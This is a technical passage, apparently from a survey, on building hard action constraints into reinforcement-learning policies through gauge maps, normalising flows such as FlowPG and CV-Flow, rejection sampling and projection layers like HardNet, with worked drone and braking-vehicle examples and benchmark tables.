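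Limits that involve several components are common on real machines. On a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the sum of the two rotor commands controls the climb and their difference controls the rotation. When Stolz and colleagues tried to describe the drone's safe actions with separate intervals, the calculation often found no solution.

A very similar radial map was tested on four tasks with ten random seeds each. One task limits the combined effort of six joints on a simulated walker, and more than 92% of possible actions break that limit. On this task, the radial map earned an average return of 1,942, compared with 235 for a method that replaces each forbidden action with a random allowed one. On the two drone tasks, however, the methods earned similar returns.

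If a tanh produces v, the gauge map can't quite reach the edge of the allowed set, because tanh never reaches 1. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026), a paper on building hard constraints into learned models, therefore treats covering a set and reaching its boundary as separate properties. Schneider and Kuhn prove that a policy restricted to the interior can come arbitrarily close to the best value, but the latent output has to grow without limit if the best action lies on the boundary. This hardly matters for the vehicle, because at 7 m a latent action of −3 already comes within 0.003 m/s² of full braking.

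### What the map costs

For a polytope, finding the first boundary hit takes one pass through the list of limits, which means five short calculations in the drone example. For a ball it takes only a square root, and for other convex sets a one-dimensional search. The way the set is described can make this step slower than necessary. Stolz and colleagues approximated the walker's limit, which is a ball, by a *zonotope*, a shape built by adding line segments. Finding each boundary hit then required solving an optimisation problem, and computation took 2.7 times as long as with the unmodified training algorithm.

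The centre is often harder to find, because the allowed set changes with the state. If the engineer already has a safe controller, its action may serve as the centre. Otherwise, the engineer can use the *Chebyshev centre*, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set, as *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (2022) proposes. Finding it for a polytope requires solving a linear program at every step. It isn't always unique: in the drone example, every point on the line segment from (−1.25, −1.25) to (−1.25, 0.68) is the centre of a largest circle. A solver could pick distant points in two nearly identical states, and the same latent action would then produce quite different accelerations.

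Tabas and Zhang avoid solving an optimization problem at every step. The map works with any interior point, so they search in advance for a single affine function of the state that gives one everywhere in the invariant set. They found such a function for a test system with three state variables. Where none exists, they propose a piecewise function.

A poorly chosen centre is still safe in exact arithmetic, but it can distort the map. With c = (−0.51, 0), half of the drone's latent actions would end up in a strip 0.01 m/s² wide. Richter and colleagues found that a centre very close to the boundary also makes the distance to the first hit numerically unreliable. They therefore look for a centre deep inside the set by fitting the largest possible box or diamond around it. Their exact method has to check every corner of that shape, which in ten dimensions means 20 corners for a diamond and 1,024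 for a box.

Some flow-matching policies, such as the one in *PolyFlow* (Ma, Yang et al., 2026), use the same search for the first boundary hit, under the name ray shooting.

### Homeomorphic polar learning

*HoP* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses polar coordinates to build a related homeomorphism, an invertible map that is continuous in both directions. The network outputs a direction and a fraction r between 0 and 1, and the map moves that fraction of the way from the centre to the boundary in that direction. In the drone example, the boundary lies 1.49 m/s² from the centre in the direction of (−0.4, 0.8), so r = 0.8 again gives (−1.53, 1.07). With several constraints, the map uses the first boundary it reaches in the chosen direction, so the result satisfies them all.

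Polar coordinates can cause the network to get stuck during training. If the best action lies on the opposite side of the centre, training reduces r until it reaches 0 and can't go lower. At r = 0 the direction has no effect on the action, so it receives no training signal. Deng and colleagues solve this by letting r become negative, so that a negative r points in the opposite direction.

They tested the method on optimisation problems, not on reinforcement learning. The network had to find good solutions to thousands of similar problems, and they compared it with a conventional optimiser:

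| Problem | Goal | Optimiser | HoP | HoP's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon with 8 sides | minimise | −29.725 | −29.717 | 16 times |
| Star-shaped, non-convex set | minimise | −0.482 | −0.389 | 158 times |
| 20 variables, 20 limits | minimise | −7.69 | −4.77 | 52 times |
| Wireless transmission | maximise | 1.379 | 1.139 | 11 times |

HoP never broke a constraint, whereas networks trained with penalties broke them in up to 23% of test cases. DC3, an earlier method that corrects the network's output step by step, also had no violations on the wireless problem, but reached only 0.338. With 20 variables, however, HoP's result falls 38% short of the optimiser's, although Deng and colleagues call it nearly optimal. They also prepare the centre for every test problem in advance, which a controller can't generally do for states it hasn't reached yet.

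The repair for negative r makes the method harder to use in a flow policy. The repaired network outputs three numbers for an action with two components, and many outputs map to the same action, so the change-of-variables formula can't give the action's density directly. The gauge map is easier to use with algorithms that need this density, such as Soft Actor-Critic.

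## Learning the map when no formula is known

Sometimes an engineer can check whether an action is allowed but can't write an invertible map onto the allowed set. For a robot arm among twenty obstacles, a program can test any motion for collisions, but the set of collision-free motions has no recognisable shape. A normalising flow can learn the map instead, though the engineer still has to supply the constraint.

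A learned map is approximate, so it may produce some forbidden actions and miss some allowed ones. At 7 m and 3 m/s, the braking vehicle may choose any acceleration from −2 to −0.918 m/s². Suppose a learned map spreads its outputs evenly from −1.95 to −0.87 instead. Its *accuracy*, the share of its outputs that are allowed, is 95.6%. Its *recall*, the share of allowed actions that it can produce, is 95.4%. Outputs above −0.918 send the vehicle into the wall. Missing the actions from −2 to −1.95 does no harm at this gap. But at a gap of 2.25 m, where only full braking is safe, all the map's outputs are forbidden if it still can't produce accelerations below −1.95 m/s².

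### Collecting allowed actions

FlowPG learns its map from examples of allowed actions, so Brahmanage and colleagues first had to collect some. The obvious way is to draw random actions and discard the forbidden ones. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the commands must satisfy a₁² + a₂² ≤ 0.05. The allowed commands form a disc that fills only 3.93% of the square of possible commands, so random sampling rejects about 96 of every 100 draws.

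They used *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* instead, which treats the current action as the position of a particle and gives the particle a random push. The particle moves freely inside the allowed set, and an infinitely high energy barrier at the boundary keeps it from leaving. After a few short steps, its position becomes the next sample and it gets another push. Every sample was an allowed action, and collecting a million took at most five minutes.

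This method needs room to move within the allowed set, and some sets don't have it. In a bike-sharing task, the policy distributes 150 bicycles among five stations with 35 places each. The numbers must be whole and add up to 150. There are 23,751 valid allocations, one for each way of distributing the 25 empty places. There are 151⁵ ways to pick five whole numbers from 0 to 150, so a random guess is valid about once in 3.3 million tries.

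For this task, Brahmanage and colleagues compiled the constraints into a *probabilistic decision diagram*, which writes each number in binary and records the valid combinations of bits. To draw a sample, a program walks down the diagram and picks each branch with probability proportional to the number of valid solutions below it. For example, the constraint x + y ≤ 2 with whole numbers from 0 to 3 has six solutions, three of which have x = 0. The program therefore picks x = 0 half the time and, when it does, chooses y evenly from 0, 1 and 2. Sampling this way makes all six solutions equally likely. The diagram for the bicycles has only 802 nodes.

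### Coupling layers

FlowPG's map is a conditional RealNVP, a flow built from *coupling layers*. Each layer splits its input into two parts, z₁ and z₂. It leaves z₁ unchanged, and shifts and rescales z₂ by amounts that depend on z₁ and the state s:

x₁ = z₁

x₂ = (z₂ − t(z₁, s)) · exp(−k(z₁, s))

Here t and k are ordinary neural networks. Suppose z = (0.5, 0.8), and the networks output t = 0.2 and k = 0.7. Then x₂ = (0.8 − 0.2) × e^(−0.7) = 0.6 × 0.497 = 0.298. To undo the step, the program reads z₁ = 0.5 from the output, computes t and k again, and recovers z₂ = 0.298/0.497 + 0.2 = 0.8. It never has to invert the networks, so they can be as complicated as the designer likes. The determinant is also easy to compute because it is the scaling factor, 0.497. FlowPG stacks six such layers, and successive layers change different components so that all of them are changed.

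The vehicle's action has only one component, so t and k could depend only on the state. The layer would shift and stretch the latent action, just as the hand-written interval map does, but it would have to learn the formula for a_max from examples.

Training adjusts the networks so that the flow assigns high density to the collected actions. Brahmanage and colleagues then freeze the flow and train a policy network to supply the latent action.

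Flows usually start from a Gaussian, but this worked badly here. Training placed the allowed actions near the centre of the latent space, and latent actions several standard deviations out often mapped to forbidden ones. Random samples from a Gaussian rarely fall that far out, but a policy network can output any number. Brahmanage and colleagues therefore used a uniform distribution from −1 to 1, which has no sparse outer region, and ended the policy network in a tanh to keep its output in that range. A uniform distribution is unsuitable for gradient-based training because its density drops abruptly to zero at the edges, so they blurred the edges with a little Gaussian noise.

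### FlowPG's accuracy and recall

Brahmanage and colleagues measured accuracy by passing 100,000 random latent points through each flow. They measured recall by running allowed actions backwards through the flow and counting how many landed between −1 and 1.

| Task | Action components | Accuracy | Recall | Training time of the flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 2 | 99.98% | 97.85% | 10 min |
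| Half Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 6 | 97.25% | 78.01% | 120 min |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3 | 87.89% | 81.61% | 60 min |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 6 | 86.58% | 83.58% | 120 min |
| Bike sharing | 5 | 85.56% | 82.35% | 60 min |

Brahmanage and colleagues also trained a GAN and a variational autoencoder on Reacher, and these reached accuracies of 98% and 83%. The recall test needs an invertible map, which neither model provides, so the researchers could judge coverage only from plots, which showed gaps.

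Low recall can reduce performance. On Half Cheetah, the policy can't reach 22% of the allowed actions. If the best action in some state is among them, the policy has to take a worse one, and training it further can't fix this because the flow is frozen. The problem also doesn't show up in the violation count.

The accuracy figures were measured on random latent actions, but a trained policy chooses the actions that earn the most reward, which may lie where the map is least accurate. In *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) ran FlowPG's published code and measured the share of the trained policy's own outputs that satisfied the constraints. This share was lower than the table's figure on Reacher (95%), Half Cheetah (78%) and a bike-sharing task with five stations (68%), but higher on Hopper (98%).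 The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed (their stations held 40 bicycles), but it shows that a flow's accuracy is a poor predictor of how often the trained policy will violate the constraints.

### Learning from violations instead of examples

Each new kind of constraint may need its own sampling method. CV-Flow, a later method from Brahmanage and colleagues, avoids sampling allowed actions altogether. It needs a function CV(a, s) that measures how badly an action breaks the constraints. CV is zero for an allowed action, and otherwise it adds up the excess over each limit. Training passes random latent actions through the flow and reduces the average of

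λ·CV(f(z, s), s) − log |det J|

With λ = 1000, the first term penalises forbidden outputs steeply. For the vehicle at 7 m, an acceleration of −0.9 instead of −0.918 moves the stopping point 1.3 cm past the wall and adds 13 to the loss. If this were the only term, the flow could confine all its outputs to a tiny safe region. The second term prevents this by lowering the loss as the outputs spread over a larger volume, so they expand until they fill the allowed set.

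The loss comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence is the average of log q(a) − log p(a), where q is the density of the flow's outputs and p is the target density. The target density is proportional to exp(−λ·CV), so it is flat over the allowed set and almost zero elsewhere. By the change-of-variables formula, log q(a) is the log-density of z minus log |det J|. The log-density of z and the target's normalising constant don't depend on the flow's weights, so they can be dropped from the loss.

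Even a perfectly trained flow would break the limits slightly. For example, a flow might stretch a uniform latent action over an interval, with CV equal to the distance outside the allowed range. When the outputs just fill that range, widening them a little more improves the second term immediately, while the penalty stays close to zero. The loss is lowest when the outputs overshoot each end by about 1/λ, or 0.001. For the vehicle's interval, about 0.2% of outputs would then be forbidden. In this idealised case, the engineer could remove the error by tightening the limits by a little more than 0.001 before training.

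CV-Flow goes back to a Gaussian latent distribution but clips latent actions at three standard deviations. It also adds a term to the policy's training objective that discourages latent actions far from the centre.

### Results on twelve tasks

Brahmanage and colleagues combined CV-Flow with Soft Actor-Critic and compared it with FlowPG and three methods without a learned map. DPre+ and SPre+ project forbidden actions and penalise the policy for proposing them. NFW uses the Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation technique that searches for better actions inside the allowed set. The table gives the violation rate before projection during training on eight tasks, averaged over ten random seeds:

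| Task | Constraint | DPre+ | SPre+ | NFW | FlowPG | CV-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R+D | Reacher, thin ring | 98.15% | 97.03% | 95.50% | 24.79% | 0.01% |
| H+D | Hopper, thin shell | 74.10% | 77.72% | 74.89% | 32.29% | 2.18% |
| R+L2 | Reacher, disc | 82.51% | 16.47% | 22.71% | 0.03% | 1.70% |
| H+M | Hopper, total power | 3.67% | 3.25% | 4.45% | 4.93% | 0.25% |
| H+O+S | Hopper, power and effort | 42.44% | 7.83% | 2.14% | 53.91% | 2.42% |
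| W+M | Walker, total power | 30.55% | 11.70% | 4.50% | 16.40% | 2.41% |
| W+O+S | Walker, power and effort | 84.89% | 20.44% | 3.00% | 47.80% | 1.55% |
| HC+O | Half Cheetah, power | 73.57% | 46.66% | 9.73% | 61.10% | 5.04% |

CV-Flow had the lowest rate on six of the eight tasks, with returns comparable to those of DPre+ and SPre+. The gain on the ring is remarkable because the ring covers only 0.8% of the possible actions and a flow can't match its shape exactly. A continuous invertible map can't turn a region without a hole into one with a hole, so the flow can at best cover all of the ring except a narrow cut. Neighbouring actions on opposite sides of the cut then have latent actions that are far apart.

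On the plain disc, CV-Flow did worse than FlowPG, with a rate of 1.70% against 0.03%. The training algorithm seems to be responsible. FlowPG uses DDPG, whose policy outputs a single action instead of a distribution, and when Brahmanage and colleagues combined CV-Flow with DDPG, its rate on the disc fell to 0.00%. On Half Cheetah, DDPG had the opposite effect. CV-Flow's rate was 35% with DDPG and 5% with Soft Actor-Critic, while FlowPG's was 61%, so more than half of the improvement over FlowPG came from changing the algorithm rather than the flow.

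After training, the CV-Flow policies still proposed forbidden actions at 5.3% of steps on Half Cheetah and 4.6% on H+O+S.

The other four tasks limit the state instead of the action. They are the ball and spaceship tasks of Dalal and colleagues, with the same linear prediction of the next state. An episode ended as soon as the system broke a limit, and the table gives the percentage of episodes that ended this way, even after projection:

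| Task | DPre+ | SPre+ | NFW | FlowPG | CV-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, one dimension | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ball, three dimensions | 16.01% | 23.16% | 0.00% | 4.07% | 0.37% |
| Spaceship, corridor | 54.32% | 23.71% | 89.54% | 59.07% | 12.06% |
| Spaceship, arena | 51.65% | 13.60% | 91.74% | 29.32% | 10.78% |

NFW never broke a limit with the three-dimensional ball, but earned a much lower return. In the spaceship tasks, CV-Flow crashed in about one training episode in nine, although projection corrected every action that broke the predicted constraint. These crashes happened because the prediction was wrong or no safe action was left, so a better map can't prevent them. By the end of training, the policies from all ten seeds earned a return of 1,000 in both tasks, so most of the crashes probably happened earlier.

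### Where the guarantee comes from

FlowPG and CV-Flow check every action before executing it, and pass forbidden ones to a solver that projects them onto the allowed set. The guarantee therefore comes from the projection, and the flow only makes projection rarely necessary. Avoiding projections saves time, and on the ring and shell tasks, where projection is slow, CV-Flow trained about ten times as fast as the methods without a learned map.

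Without projection, even the best accuracy in FlowPG's table would be too low for a safety-critical machine. If 99.98% of actions are allowed and errors are independent, the chance of at least one forbidden action in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. For a vehicle that makes two decisions a second, 1,000 steps is about eight minutes of driving. With Hopper's accuracy of 87.89%, the chance is 72% after ten steps. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 steps, the map could make at most one error in 100,000 actions. Real errors are not independent, since successive states are similar, so they would probably cluster.

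Unlike a hand-written map, a learned map is a neural network, so its safety depends on its weights. Each of FlowPG's six layers contains two networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, for a total of roughly 800,000 weights, compared with 67,000 in the braking policy. Proving the map safe without the projection would be a harder verification problem than the one the map was meant to avoid.

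The fallback can fail too. Theile and colleagues point out that when the allowed set isn't convex, a solver may get stuck and return an action that is still forbidden.

### Learning from yes-or-no answers

CV-Flow requires a measure of how far an action is from being allowed, but a collision checker may return only yes or no. *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (Theile, Bernardini and colleagues, 2023) proposed *action mapping* for this case. A generator network first learns to produce all the allowed actions by querying a *feasibility model*, a program that says whether an action is allowed in a given state. A second network then learns which latent action to give the generator. Engineers can train the generator without operating the machine and reuse it for other tasks with the same constraints.

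The generator should turn evenly spread latent points into evenly spread allowed actions. In each training step, it produces a batch of actions for a given state, 1,024 in the later experiments. The algorithm estimates their density by placing a small Gaussian on each one. It also shifts the actions slightly at random, to explore just outside the region the generator covers, and uses the feasibility model to check whether the shifted actions are allowed. It uses the results to estimate the size of the allowed set, and hence the density that an even spread would have. The training step then moves the generator's outputs away from forbidden or crowded regions and towards allowed regions with too few actions.

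The measure of mismatch matters when the allowed set is in separate pieces, such as paths to the left and right of an obstacle. One version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence mainly penalises missing allowed actions, so the generator tends to cover both pieces and the forbidden gap between them. The reverse version mainly penalises forbidden outputs, so the generator may miss one piece. Theile and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a compromise. Under any of these measures, a continuous generator that reaches both pieces must also produce some forbidden actions in between.

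Action mapping's developers decided against normalising flows, citing evidence that flows need a prohibitive number of layers to match a target in more than one dimension. FlowPG's results suggest this objection is too strong, since six layers were enough for 99.98% accuracy on a disc, although accuracy was lower on most of the other tasks. Action mapping also gives up invertibility, which Richter and colleagues value because it prevents several latent actions from producing the same action and lets a designer convert recorded demonstrations into latent actions for training.

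Theile and colleagues tested the complete method in December 2024 on the robot arm and the fixed-wing aircraft described earlier, with three training runs per method. On the arm, action mapping learned about as fast as projection and violated fewer constraints. When they also made the arm stand still instead of taking any remaining forbidden action, it never broke a constraint and performed best. Choosing an action took 1.45 milliseconds, compared with 6.70 for projection and 0.87 for an unconstrained policy. Training took 16.8 hours, compared with 23.5 for projection, and 5.5 of the 16.8 hours went to training the generator.

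The aircraft has no such fallback, because it can't stop. Action mapping still did clearly better than projection, partly because it is less sensitive to errors in the feasibility model. Projection places corrected actions exactly on the boundary, where a small error in the model makes them unsafe. The bumps in the density estimate tend to keep action mapping a little inside the boundary, which is safer but excludes some allowed actions. Improving the model helped up to a point. When it checked only 4 points along each path, the policy was barely better than ordinary Soft Actor-Critic, but checking more than 32 brought no further benefit.

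Theile and colleagues state that their method gives no strict safety guarantee. *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies action mapping to drones and repeats the warning.

### Discrete actions and rejection

Many decisions are choices from a list, such as which district each ambulance should wait in. With three ambulances and ten districts there are 1,000 possible allocations, and rules about how far ambulances may move or spread out forbid many of them. *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Karunasena and colleagues, 2023) adapted flows to such problems. For each ambulance, the flow outputs one number per district, and the ambulance goes to the district with the largest number. This is called an *argmax flow* because *argmax* means the position of the largest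 number.

Many different sets of numbers lead to the same allocation, so the change-of-variables formula can't give its exact probability. Chen and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on its log probability and use a weighted average of the two.

The flow proposes a batch of allocations, a checking program rejects the forbidden ones, and the controller picks one of the rest at random. The policy never executes a forbidden allocation as long as the checker is correct and the batch contains an allowed one. In the task with 1,000 allocations, the batch held 64, whereas the usual method, action masking, checks all 1,000 at every step. In a similar task with 729 allocations, rejection needed more training steps than masking but took about a tenth of the time.

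Rejection changes the policy, and training has to account for this. If the flow gives an allowed allocation a probability of 2% and all allowed allocations together 10%, the controller chooses that allocation 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues derived a correction to the training signal for this rescaling. When they left it out, the share of allowed proposals fell quickly, and the program crashed if a batch had none. The share probably fell because allowed allocations lose probability whenever they turn out badly, while forbidden ones are never tried and so never lose any.

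The method works poorly when few actions are allowed. A batch of 64 random proposals almost certainly contains an allowed action if one in ten actions is allowed, but has only a 6% chance of containing one if one in a thousand is.

Rejection can also replace the learned map in continuous tasks. The ARAM method of Hung and colleagues draws actions from an ordinary policy until one is allowed. To reduce rejections, it trains the policy as if each rejected action had left the state unchanged and incurred a penalty. The policy's own outputs were allowed more often than FlowPG's on six of eight tasks, equally often on one and less often on one. In the four tasks they timed, ARAM took 45 to 64 seconds to generate a million actions, while FlowPG took 71 to 211. An engineer should therefore try this simpler method before training a flow.

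### Newer learned maps

If the checker is quick, a program can combine it with a learned map to repair forbidden actions. Schneider and Kuhn describe such a method, Homeomorphic Projection, which learns an invertible map between the allowed set and a ball. It converts a forbidden action into a latent point and moves the point towards the centre of the ball, using bisection and the checker to find where the action becomes allowed. This works only for sets that can be deformed into a ball, which excludes rings and sets in several pieces.

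*Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (Chzhen and Donti, 2026) drops this restriction. Its method, FAB, uses an encoder network to turn a proposed action into a latent point, moves the point into a ball if it lies outside, and uses a decoder network to turn it back into an action. The two networks first learn to reproduce allowed actions. Training then pushes the latent points of allowed actions into the ball and those of forbidden actions out of it, while a third network learns to tell allowed actions from forbidden ones and evaluates the decoder's outputs.

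They tested FAB on optimisation problems whose allowed set consists of two separate crescents. The ranges cover three kinds of objective:

| Method | Allowed outputs | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| FAB, one decoder | 83.5–96.8% | 0.4–0.6 ms |
| FAB, two decoders | 100% | 0.5–0.6 ms |
| FSNet, which corrects outputs iteratively | 98.3–99.3% | 3.4–4.4 ms |
| Homeomorphic Projection | 73.9–76.1% | 240–247 ms |

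The two decoders' outputs are blended continuously, so the ball's image is a single connected set. Despite the 100% success rate, either some latent points must give forbidden actions between the crescents, or FAB reaches only one crescent. FAB's solutions were further from the optimum with two decoders than with one, which would fit the second explanation. Even 1,500 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.2%.

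FAB did less well in reinforcement learning. In a simulated task where a robot drives to a series of goals, it entered hazard zones 24 times per 1,000 steps on average, compared with 54 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and 167 for ordinary PPO. But its average reward was −1.12, against 2.24 and 13.26 for the other two, and a robot that stood still would earn about zero. Part of the problem may be that Chzhen and Donti labelled an action safe in the training data if it caused no immediate violation. For a robot with momentum, this is the same mistake as requiring only that the braking vehicle's next position be short of the wall.

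## Training the policy through a map or a projection

Training a policy involves calculating how a small change in its output would change the return. Any function between the network and the motors affects this calculation, whether it is a constraint map or a step that corrects forbidden actions.

### The gradient through a map

Suppose the policy network μ, with weights θ, outputs one latent action z per state without randomness. The executed action is a = f_s(z), and the critic estimates the return as Q(s, a). By the chain rule, the estimate changes with the weights at the rate

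∇Q · ∇f · ∇μ

Here ∇Q describes how the critic's estimate changes with the action, ∇f how the action changes with the latent action, and ∇μ how the latent action changes with the weights. FlowPG averages the product of the three over past states. Its ∇f is a product of six matrices, one for each coupling layer.

With a gap of 7 m and a speed of 3 m/s, the braking vehicle's interval map has a slope of 0.227 at z = 1. If the critic estimates that each extra 1 m/s² adds 3 to the return, raising z by 0.01 adds about 0.007. With a gap of 10 m, the slope is 0.84 and the same change in z adds about 0.025. The training signal therefore shrinks in proportion to the width of the allowed set.

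### Real or latent actions for the critic

FlowPG's critic takes the real action as its input. The algorithm stores each executed action and trains on the stored steps repeatedly. If the flow outputs a forbidden action, the algorithm stores the projected action, but the policy update still uses the output before projection. The critic may then have to evaluate a forbidden action, although it was trained only on allowed ones. Brahmanage and colleagues expected little harm from this because projections were rare and usually small.

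CV-Flow stores the latent action and trains the critic on it. The flow and any projection then count as part of the environment, so the chain rule no longer includes ∇f. On the ring and shell tasks, Brahmanage and colleagues found that CV-Flow trained at least twice as fast as FlowPG, which they attribute to not differentiating through the flow. However, the critic has to learn the map's effect from experience. For the vehicle, for example, z = 1 means accelerating at 1.52 m/s² when the gap is 10 m but braking at 1.05 m/s² when it is 3 m.

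Both methods freeze the flow before reinforcement learning starts. FlowPG suggests refining the flow on newly encountered states if the state space is large, but its experiments did not require this. Refining the flow is easier if the critic uses real actions, because the stored actions keep their meaning. Stored latent actions would correspond to different accelerations after every change to the flow, so the program would have to recompute them with the flow's inverse.

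### Entropy, exact and approximate

Soft Actor-Critic also needs the density of the action for its entropy bonus. The change-of-variables formula gives it exactly:

log π(a|s) = log μ(z|s) − log |det J|

where μ(z|s) is now the density from which the policy draws z. With a hand-written map, the determinant takes one line of code. With a learned flow, the program would have to compute it through all the layers and differentiate it as well.

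CV-Flow uses a shortcut based on how the flow was trained. A well-trained flow turns a standard Gaussian, with density N(z), into an even spread over the allowed set. If that set has volume V(s), then

log N(z) − log |det J| ≈ −log V(s)

Subtracting this from the exact formula cancels the determinant. Since log N(z) equals −‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, the result is

log π(a|s) ≈ log μ(z|s) + ‖z‖²/2 + K(s)

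K(s) contains all the terms that don't depend on the action, including −log V(s). Brahmanage and colleagues drop K(s), which doesn't affect the policy update but does change what the critic learns, because K(s) differs between states. The approximation therefore removes the vehicle's mild incentive to keep its distance from the wall.

The squared term is essential. For a one-dimensional Gaussian policy with mean m and spread σ, the average of log μ + z²/2 is, up to a constant,

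(m² + σ² − 1)/2 − ln σ

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the standard Gaussian, and it is smallest at m = 0 and σ = 1. Without the squared term only −ln σ remains, so the bonus keeps growing as σ increases, which pushes latent actions into regions where the flow is inaccurate. Removing the term increased violations on all but one task and made it hard for the agent to learn on every task.

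The approximation fails wherever the flow does not spread its outputs evenly. With a tanh map, for example, the formula would put the log density 0.4 too low at z = 2 and 1.6 too high at z = 4, even with the right K(s). CV-Flow's clipping at three standard deviations avoids the far tail, but the densities will still be wrong wherever the flow covers part of the allowed set too thinly.

### Limiting drift from recorded data

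The same cancellation is useful in *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains only on a fixed set of recorded steps. The critic's estimates are unreliable for actions unlike those in the recordings, so the policy should not move too far from the recorded actions. Brahmanage and colleagues note that this resembles constrained learning, because offline methods often treat unfamiliar actions as invalid.

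Suppose a flow turns a standard Gaussian into the distribution of recorded actions, β(a|s). For any policy that acts through this flow,

log π(a|s) − log β(a|s) = log μ(z|s) − log N(z)

The determinant appears in both densities on the left and cancels. The divergence between the policy and the data therefore equals the divergence between the latent policy and a Gaussian, which has the simple formula above. A latent mean of 0.5 with a spread of 1 gives a divergence of 0.125, however complicated the recorded distribution is. An engineer can limit the policy's drift from the data by limiting the latent mean and spread.

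This limit relies on the flow fitting the data well. It can't replace a safety constraint, because the recordings show what earlier drivers did, which may include braking too late.

### Projection and the zero gradient

A projection layer replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. If the allowed set is a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, the policy outputs (3, 0) and (3.1, 0) both become (1, 0). Moving the output slightly towards or away from the centre doesn't change the executed action, so the gradient in that direction is zero. A small sideways move from (3, 0) still changes the action, but only by about a third of the distance moved. For example, (3, 0.1) becomes roughly (1, 0.033).

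At 7 m and 3 m/s, the vehicle's allowed interval ends at −0.918 m/s², and projection turns every higher output into −0.918. If the best acceleration is −1.5 and the network outputs 1, the gradient in this state is exactly zero because a one-dimensional action has no sideways direction, so the network gets no signal to brake harder. Brahmanage and colleagues point out that zero gradients matter most early in training, when most outputs are forbidden. They attribute the lower returns of plain projection in their experiments to this problem, although plain projection also trained faster than FlowPG.

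Maps also shrink the gradient. The slope of tanh at z = 3 is about 1% of its slope at 0. The square-root map for a disc does better, keeping 3% of the gradient along the ray and 32% across it at a distance of 3 from the centre. Across the ray, this is almost the same as projection. The advantage of a map is that its slope never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, so the network can recover, though slowly. The advantages of projection are that it leaves allowed actions unchanged, with a slope of 1, and can reach the boundary exactly.

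Projection also makes the density formula invalid. Suppose the policy draws accelerations from a Gaussian centred on the vehicle's interval, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². About 28% of the draws fall outside the interval, and projection moves each of them to the nearer limit. A single point with positive probability has no finite density, so Soft Actor-Critic can't compute the entropy of the executed actions and has to use the entropy of the proposed ones.

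The usual remedy for the zero gradient is to penalise the network for proposing forbidden actions, as in DPre+ and SPre+, so that training pushes its proposals back towards the allowed set.

### Constraint layers with a formula

Finding the nearest allowed point generally requires an optimisation solver, which is slow if the program has to run it at every training step. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, avoid the solver when the constraints are linear. They write the limits as b_l ≤ A y ≤ b_u, where A and both bounds may depend on the state, and correct the network's output y by

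y + A⁺ [ReLU(b_l − A y) − ReLU(A y − b_u)]

The brackets contain the amount by which the output breaks each limit. The matrix A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ converts these amounts into a change to the output that removes every violation and leaves the other constrained quantities as they were.

For the drone approaching a wall, a₁ must be between −2 and −0.5 m/s², and a₂ − a₁ can be at most 3. The output (−1.2, 2.5) exceeds the second limit by 0.7. HardNet leaves a₁ unchanged and returns (−1.2, 1.8), a move of 0.7. The nearest allowed point is (−0.85, 2.15), which is 0.49 from the original output. HardNet's move is longer, but it is computed with a formula that needs no search.

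The formula requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so there can be no more two-sided limits than outputs. The full drone example also limits a₂ to between −2 and 2, which makes three rows for two outputs, so AAᵀ has no inverse. Using a general pseudoinverse instead also fails, because it gives (−1.13, 1.93), where a₂ − a₁ is 3.07, still above the limit.

Min and Azizan prove that if ordinary networks can approximate a class of functions to any accuracy, networks with the layer can do the same for every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. They show that the layer multiplies the approximation error by at most a fixed constant.

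The HardNet paper also shows that the gradient vanishes when the change that would improve the result is a linear combination of the directions perpendicular to the violated limits. If there are fewer limits than outputs, some directions of improvement always leave a nonzero gradient. In a small demonstration with two outputs and one limit, training on a single example got stuck at the boundary, but recovered with a second example or a tenfold higher learning rate. The paper describes such cases as rare, because other examples in a batch usually provide a gradient. For the vehicle, however, HardNet is equivalent to clipping, so any state with a forbidden output contributes no gradient.

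Their control experiment involved a wheeled robot that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles, with barrier functions supplying the limits:

| Method | Cost of the trajectory | Largest accumulated violation | Computation on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, corrected by a solver | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| Ordinary network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.2 ms |
| Network with a penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
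| DC3, step-by-step correction | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

HardNet cut the cost by 45% compared with the corrected fixed controller, because its network learned during training to steer around the obstacles. Training used simulated trajectories with known equations of motion, so the result does not show how well the layer works with a learned critic.

### More limits than outputs

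*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction on the number of linear limits. If the output breaks a limit, the layer goes through combinations of limits, each containing no more limits than the output has dimensions. For each combination, it produces a candidate by moving the output to a point where those limits hold with equality. It then discards the candidates that break any other limit and returns the remaining one nearest to the original output.

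For the drone's output (−1.2, 2.5), correcting only a₂ gives (−1.2, 2), which still breaks the limit on a₂ − a₁. Correcting only the difference gives (−0.85, 2.15), which breaks the limit on a₂. The nearest allowed candidate is the corner where both limits meet, (−1, 2). When a combination of limits leaves more than one possible point, such as a whole edge, a second trained output chooses the point.

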